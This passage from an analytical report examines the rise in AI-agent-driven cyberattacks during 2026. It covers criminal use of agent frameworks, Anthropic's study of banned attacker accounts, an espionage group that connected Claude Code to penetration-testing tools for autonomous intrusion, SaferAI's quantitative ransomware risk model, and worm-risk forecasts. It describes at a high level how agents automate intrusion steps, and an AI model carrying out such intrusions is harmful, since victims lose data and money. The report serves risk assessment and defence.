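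The Uber case also shows why automating a single step may not help attackers much. The script made finding passwords almost effortless, but people still had to choose a victim, explore its systems and turn the access into money, so those steps limited what attackers could do. Unlike the script, agents can also do some of the later work.

The consulting company NorForge found control panels that criminals had left unprotected, so its researchers could read the criminals' instructions to Cairn and see the results. Some instructions were only a few words long and amounted to a request for credit cards or cryptocurrency. Cairn failed about 90% of the time, but it found both.

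Each target cost $4.17 on average and each success about $50, or roughly one success for every 12 targets. At $50 an hour, the rate that Fang and colleagues assumed for an expert, $4.17 would pay for five minutes of work. Few experts could investigate an unfamiliar organisation in that time, even if they succeeded only once in 12 attempts. Sanabria considers the criminals' approach inefficient and notes that they could have done the job for less with models running on their own machines. People who forget to protect their own control panels are probably among the least competent users, so more skilled criminals may spend less per success.

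Criminals may not attack every easy target, even when attacks are cheap. The Uber attackers went for the most popular company first, and the 50,000th on their list may have had nothing worth $50. Stolen cards and cryptocurrency are fairly easy to turn into cash, but extorting a company means choosing a demand, negotiating and collecting the payment. If those steps still need people, cheap break-ins will leave attackers with a lot of access they don't use, as the script did in 2016. Sanabria's argument is therefore strongest for crimes that need little work after the break-in. It also helps explain how an agent that fails nine times out of ten can still be dangerous, because an attacker with plenty of targets can move on to the next one.

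### Other explanations for the rise

The NCSC gives no number for its "marked rise". According to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026), CISA wouldn't say how many federal agencies were affected, and ThreatRoundup notes that the FBI's December notice gives no count of incidents. Without these counts, something other than extra attacks might explain the rise.

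Better detection probably explains some of it. Defenders can often identify ARTEX because the word "artex" may appear in the information that its traffic sends to a server. Once the FBI and others published such signs, defenders could recognise attacks that they would previously have recorded as ordinary. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* that Amazon executives also say the tools leave recognisable traces. Noisy attacks are also easier to detect, so agents may account for a larger share of detected attacks than of all attacks.

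Victims may also be reporting more. A company that reads an FBI warning about ARTEX is more likely to check for it and to mention AI when it contacts the authorities. Most of the big warnings came out between 30 October and 24 November, so they could have affected the reports behind the NCSC's statement, including reports of attacks in September.

Another possibility is that existing attackers have changed tools. The six groups Microsoft named were using ARTEX for work they already did. If a group made ten attacks a month by hand and now makes ten with agents, AI-assisted attacks have risen by ten and the total hasn't changed. The agents might still save the group labour or raise its success rate.

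Cheap open models are a cause of the rise. The NCSC attributes the lower costs to free frameworks combined with either cheap, capable models or commercial ones accessed through illegal resellers. If the models contributed most, attackers will write new frameworks whenever someone removes an old one. If the frameworks contributed most, slowing their distribution might help, though the withdrawal of ARTEX isn't encouraging.

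Different data would separate these explanations:

| Explanation | What the data would show |
|---|---|
| AI is causing additional attacks | Total attacks rise, including on decoy servers, and groups hit more victims after they adopt agents |
| Better detection | Old logs, searched again for the same signs, contain nearly as many agent attacks from before September |
| More reporting | Victims' own records show little change, but they tell the authorities about more of the attacks |
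| Attackers are switching tools | Attacks without AI fall by about as much as AI-assisted attacks rise |
| Cheap models matter more than frameworks | The rise follows the release of a model and appears among users of many frameworks |

Some of this work is feasible now. Companies that keep old logs could search them for signs of agents, although logs from before July can't contain traces of ARTEX, and earlier agents may have left different ones. Incident-response companies could publish their total number of cases and the share that involved AI. It would be harder to learn what particular groups did before and after they adopted agents, because investigators see only some of their attacks.

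Attackers are almost certainly using agents more. ARTEX didn't exist in the spring, and by December agencies in two countries were dealing with its victims. It is less certain that the total number of attacks has grown. Martin reported in September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The best evidence of additional attacks is the criminals using Cairn, who need an agent to do everything and presumably couldn't have attacked those targets before.

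### What marks out the highest-risk users

Anthropic has better data on who the attackers are, because it can see what they ask its models to do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's intentions and skill, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or potential harm.

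Skill was a poor guide to the rest of a user's score, with a correlation of only 0.28, or about 8% of the variation. The number of different techniques a user tried was about as poor a guide. The best single marker of a high score was using AI to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Only 54 of the 832 users did this, and they scored 56.4 on average, against 46.8 for the whole group. Most users wanted help with preparation, and 69% had the model help them develop tools, mainly malware.

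The share of users with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, but they also saw more low- and mid-skilled users asking for help with live operations. This second increase is harder to attribute to detection alone, though a company that gets better at spotting live operations will find more of them.

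These scores measure how dangerous Anthropic judged each user's work with AI to be. They can't be used to work out how much the model added, because nobody knows what the users would have achieved without it. The sample also leaves out attackers who escaped detection and those who used other companies' models, such as the DeepSeek models that later became popular with ARTEX users. Claude graded the users' skill from their prompts and tool use, so grading errors may partly explain the low correlation.

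The maximum score of 100 went to one user, the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users each did, but it stood out because it had connected Claude Code to open-source penetration-testing tools. This let the agent scan systems, exploit a flaw in a web server, collect credentials and move through the network by itself. People set the strategy and directed the final theft of data.

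In a study published on 3 June 2026, Guru and colleagues expected that software of this kind would increasingly separate the most dangerous attackers from the rest. About a month later, anyone with a GitHub account could get ARTEX, a free program that connected a model to similar tools. The espionage group had needed to build its own. ARTEX packages much of an attack for reuse, as Metasploit did with single exploits.

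## A risk model that counts attackers and attempts as well as success

Neither the FBI nor the NCSC has published a count of the attacks that agents caused in 2026, so nobody can add up the extra harm, but it can still be estimated from its parts. Most tests of AI models measure how often an attack succeeds, but harm also depends on how many people attack, how often they try and how much the victim loses from each success.

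### Multiplying four numbers

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a December 2025 report led by the AI safety organisation SaferAI, estimates the yearly harm from one type of attack as:

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × success rate × loss per success

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 attackers make 10 attempts each, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. That makes 500 successes and $25 million in harm. If agents then triple the number of attackers and quadruple the attempts each one makes, 6,000 of 120,000 attempts succeed and the harm grows twelvefold, to $300 million. A laboratory test that compared success rates would show no difference, because the rate is still 5%.

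The success rate can fall while harm rises. The 2,000 new attackers are probably less skilled than the original 1,000. If the new attackers succeed only 1% of the time, the average success rate drops to 2.3%, but there are still 2,800 successes and $140 million in harm, more than five times the original amount.

### From benchmark scores to dollars

The SaferAI report applies the formula to nine kinds of attack. Amateurs use phishing to redirect invoice payments. Individuals and very small groups steal data using passwords they bought, or steal passwords to sell. Criminal groups of about ten people flood websites with traffic, or use ransomware against small or large companies. State-level attackers sabotage small or large electricity networks, and the most capable states spy on arms manufacturers.

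Each model divides its attack into steps from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It includes only steps whose failure would stop the attack, estimates the chance of each step given that the one before it worked, and multiplies the chances together. These are the estimates for ransomware against small companies, without AI:

| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Find a target, and obtain an exploit and other tools | 100% |
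| Break in | 60% |
| Run malicious code | 50% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% |
| Explore the network | 85% |
| Move to other machines | 65% |
| Collect data | 90% |
| Keep control of the malware from outside | 90% |
| Copy the data out | 85% |
| Encrypt the victim's files | 80% |
| All of these | 6.4% |

In the model, attackers always obtain an exploit, with or without AI, so downloading public code doesn't count as a contribution from the agent. If a perfect exploit made every break-in succeed, the overall success rate in the table would rise only from 6.4% to 10.7%, because the attackers would still have to complete the rest of the attack.

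The researchers used two benchmarks to add AI to the risk model. Cybench consists of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real flaws for which companies paid bounties. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to imagine that attackers had an AI that could solve a given task and all the easier ones. They asked the experts to estimate how many attackers there would be, how many attempts each would make, and how likely each step would be to work.

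The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each number in the model, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their reasons and revised their answers. This took so much work that they did it only for the model of ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates while playing five invented experts, such as a malware analyst and a threat intelligence analyst. A computer then drew random values from the ranges many thousands of times to produce a range for the total harm.

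### Ransomware through known flaws

None of the nine models combines low-skilled attackers with known exploits. The closest model covers ransomware against small companies, where attackers break in through n-days in internet-facing software. But these attackers are skilled, work in groups of about ten with around $1 million to spend, and rent their ransomware from a larger gang.

Such groups didn't need AI to profit from public code. One of the report's examples is Ghost, a ransomware group that began attacking out-of-date systems in early 2021. It used publicly available exploit code and reached organisations in more than 70 countries.

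The model assumes that, without AI, 10 groups each make 200 attempts a year and succeed 6.4% of the time. Each success causes about $0.8 million in losses, for a total of $102 million a year. About four-fifths of that is recovery costs, and the rest is ransom.

The simulated experts produced these estimates for attackers with AI:

| | Late-2025 AI | AI that solves all the benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
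| Groups | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of breaking in | 66% | 77% |
| Total harm per year | $103 million | $196 million |
| 5th to 95th percentile of total harm | $8.8 million to $1.75 billion | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

The $102 million figure is the product of best guesses, while the $103 million figure is the most likely value in a very skewed distribution whose average is much higher. The $1 million difference between them therefore doesn't measure the harm late-2025 AI added. When the researchers compared averages, late-2025 AI increased the harm in this model and in six of the other eight.

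The human experts expected far larger increases, in places more than ten times larger. Their probabilities mostly matched those of the simulated experts, differing by under 6% on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If agents mainly let more people attack more often, these quantities would change most, so the $196 million estimate may be much too low.

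The human experts also disagreed with one another. Some thought the main obstacles to joining the ransomware business aren't technical, so AI couldn't remove them. For example, LockBit, once the most active ransomware gang, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to use old ransomware code that anyone can download. The counterargument was that victims are more likely to pay a gang whose name they recognise. AI could let a gang attempt more attacks by taking over the most time-consuming technical work, but the gang might not want to if that brought more police attention.

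The formula is hardest to use for low-skilled attackers, the group that agents might change most. If almost none of them can currently complete this kind of attack, the baseline is close to zero and stays close to zero when doubled or tripled. The SaferAI report acknowledges this problem with the example of script kiddies attacking a uranium plant. Modelers then have to estimate the new number of attackers directly, without historical data.

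### What limits the growth

The invented rise from $25 million to $300 million assumed that attackers would never run out of victims. Suppose instead that only 5,000 organisations have the flaw, that attackers spread their attempts evenly, and that an organisation loses $50,000 the first time someone breaks in and nothing after that. Before agents, each organisation faces two attempts and has about a 10% chance of a break-in, so the total harm is about $24 million. With agents, each faces 24 attempts. The table adds one limit at a time:

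| Assumption | Organisations breached | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on victims | 6,000 | $300 million |
| Only 5,000 vulnerable organisations, with one loss each | 3,540 | $177 million |
| Half of them also patch before anyone attacks | 1,770 | $89 million |
| Defenders also notice more attacks, cutting the success rate to 3% | 1,300 | $65 million |

Harm still grows, but by a factor of 2.7 instead of 12. Even 2.7 may be too high, because the calculation treats attempts as independent. If an exploit fails because of how a server is set up, 23 more attackers with the same exploit will fail too.

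However, the limit on victims applies to one flaw at a time. Researchers keep disclosing new flaws, and an organisation that recovers from one break-in may suffer another through a different flaw. The SaferAI researchers saw no shortage of targets for ransomware, because the world has tens of millions of small companies and many of them patch slowly. The supply of victims therefore seriously limits a campaign built around one exploit, but probably not ransomware as a whole.

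The loss per successful attack may also fall. Attackers presumably target the most profitable victims they can handle, so extra attacks will tend to hit organisations with less to lose.

### Finding the step that holds attackers back

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind track how AI changes the cost of each stage of an attack, and they design their tests around the stages that hold attackers back. A test might compare how quickly people finish a stage with AI and with existing tools, or record how complicated the prompts have to be, as a sign of how much the user needs to know. They propose combining the results into a single score for how much a model reduces the cost of attacks, possibly giving more weight to common or critical attacks.

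This method could supply one of the inputs to the SaferAI model, though it doesn't estimate harm in dollars. The SaferAI researchers estimated that an average ransomware attempt takes one person about five days, so six people could make about six attempts a week. They halved that because a small group would struggle to manage so many. That gives about 150 attempts a year, and they settled on 200 after considering other evidence. If DeepMind's tests showed that an agent halves the labour, the same reasoning would give about 300 attempts, as long as the group could manage them. The simulated experts expected even an AI that solves every benchmark task to raise the number only from 200 to 250, because they thought the risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure would hold attackers back.

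DeepMind's combined score could mislead, though. If two stages of an attack each stop a low-skilled attacker and AI makes only one of them easy, an average would show substantial progress, but the attacker still couldn't finish. The SaferAI model avoids this problem by multiplying the chances of success at each step, so a single chance near zero keeps the product near zero.

### Worms and rare exploits

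For some attacks, the hard step is getting an exploit that hardly anyone has. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) studied worms, which are malicious programs that spread between computers by themselves, and focused on those that destroy or encrypt data. They concluded that the main obstacle to making such a worm is getting what they call an "elite exploit". It must work without any action by the victim, let the attacker run code remotely with at least administrator privileges, and be effective against more than 10 million systems.

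In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked exploits of this kind that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, attackers had used them in two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya. Microsoft had released a patch about a month before the leak, so the worms spread through an n-day for which exploit code was public. The public code removed the main obstacle to these attacks, and the attackers did not need AI to use it.

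Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. They think worse versions of either could have caused around $100 billion. WannaCry, for example, contained an accidental "kill switch" that halted it after seven hours.

Public repositories rarely contain exploits this powerful, so an agent that only finds and runs public code can't supply the exploit a major worm needs until somebody leaks or publishes another. The PHP flaws of October 2026 affected more than enough systems, but most of the public code for them didn't work. An agent that can write such exploits itself would not depend on a leak or publication. Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters, with 17 to 21 respondents in each round. They asked what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite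 exploit in three months of full-time work.

The scenario assumes that anyone can download the AI and that it has no safeguards. In the two researchers' risk model, this scenario would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. The respondents' median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The researchers say their figures are accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

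Much of the increase would come from the number of people who could attack. The report estimates that there are 10,000 to 100,000 individual professional hackers. If these are the moderately skilled hackers in the scenario, a quarter of them would be 2,500 to 25,000 people. Many of them would never release a worm, but hobbyists often released them between 1998 and 2005, when computers were easier to attack.

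Ransomware attacks on small companies can start from an ordinary exploit for one neglected program, and public repositories have plenty of those. An agent that repairs rough public code may therefore remove a low-skilled attacker's main obstacle to breaking in, unless a good Metasploit module has already done so. But easier break-ins don't make victims more willing to pay. In the SaferAI model, only about 30% of technically successful attacks end in a ransom payment.

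### Organisations that patch slowly

Most of the extra attacks will probably fall on organisations that patch slowly, which Murphy and Stone (2025) call "trailing-edge organizations" in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*. Like Sanabria, they argue that there were always more vulnerable organisations than attackers could attack. Many organisations could neglect security and get away with it because attacking them wasn't worth a skilled person's time. When agents do enough of that person's work, these organisations lose that protection even though their own systems haven't changed.

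Many businesses neglect basic security measures. Murphy and Stone cite a 2025 UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication. A business without such an update policy may still patch quickly if its computers update automatically.

Large companies can be slow too. In March 2017, the credit agency Equifax learned of a serious flaw in some of its software and began patching within days, but it missed one old web application. Attackers got in through that application in May, and the company noticed only at the end of July, after they had taken records on about 148 million Americans. Years earlier, an internal audit had recommended automatic patching and a complete list of the company's systems, but Equifax hadn't carried out those recommendations. Easier access to information about flaws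 would therefore not have been enough to prevent the breach.

The invented example shows that the extra risk can fall unevenly. An organisation that patches in time goes from a 10% chance of a break-in to none. One that stays unpatched faces 24 attempts instead of two, which raises its chance from 10% to 52% even with better detection.

Murphy and Stone also consider whether attackers already hold back to avoid doing so much damage that a government responds. They doubt this would continue, because restraint is harder to coordinate among many attackers and attackers can't always predict the damage. For example, the criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline in 2021 caused fuel shortages they said they hadn't intended.

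The argument is more convincing for the number of victims than for the money lost. A small firm that nobody bothered to attack before may have little worth stealing, while one break-in at a company like Equifax can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The SaferAI results, which are simulated experts' guesses, offer some support, since AI increased the number of groups attacking small companies but hardly changed the number attacking large ones. Nobody has yet compared how quickly the victims of the 2026 attacks patched with how quickly similar organisations did.

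### How much is guesswork

Even the SaferAI estimates for a world without AI rest largely on judgement. To estimate that there are 10 ransomware groups, SaferAI started with an assumed 700 partners of ransomware gangs and treated 200 of them as groups of the right size. It then assumed that 40% of these attack small companies, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through software flaws. Some of these percentages come from surveys and others are guesses. The plausible ranges are 1 to 40 groups and 75 to 500 attempts per group.

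The estimates of what AI adds rely even more on judgement, because no data connect a benchmark score to the number of criminals. One of the nine experts apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a number with AI that was three times lower. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The simulated experts sometimes expected a more capable AI to do less harm than a weaker one. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They published the numbers partly so that other experts could say exactly where they disagree.

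Evidence from 2026 can replace some of the guesses, and the number of attempts needs the largest revision. In the SaferAI baseline, a group of ten people breaks into about 120 companies a year. In August and September 2026, one person directing a few hundred agents broke into 395 organisations through print-management software. Even if 77% of the attempts had worked, the attacker would have needed more than 500 in about two months. The simulated experts put the 95th percentile at 712 attempts per group for a whole year, with an AI that solves all the benchmark tasks. Investigators noticed the campaign because it was so large, so it is weak evidence about the average gang, but it does show that the upper limit was too low.

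The late-2025 estimates also assume an outdated level of AI ability, since they rely on a Cybench score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a BountyBench score for OpenAI's o3, which was already old. Models have since broken into well-protected practice networks without human help, so the estimates for an AI that solves every benchmark task are probably the better guide now. In the worm forecasts, the median expert expected AI to reach the elite-exploit threshold in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029, but both answered before Claude Mythos Preview. Halstead and Righetti now consider those dates conservative and find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable model as good as Mythos Preview would already meet the threshold.

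The case for raising the success rate is weaker. The criminals using Cairn succeeded against roughly one target in 12, and most attackers who tried the public PHP exploits failed. These rates aren't directly comparable with the model's 6.4%, which counts only complete ransomware attacks. But they fit the pattern in the invented example, where many low-effort attempts by less skilled people increase total harm even as the average attempt becomes less likely to succeed.

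The estimate of the number of attackers is harder to revise. Some of the thousands of exposed ARTEX control panels are run by researchers and professional testers, and the six groups that Microsoft named were attacking organisations before they adopted ARTEX. RAND's later test suggests that novices could now do much more, but it doesn't show how many of them will try.

The models also need to include defenders' responses. The SaferAI researchers left these out because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. Software makers were issuing patches at record rates by September 2026, but a patch reduces harm only where somebody installs it. Loss per success has the least new evidence, because the 2026 reports mostly count organisations, accounts and stolen records, and few include the cost of an attack.
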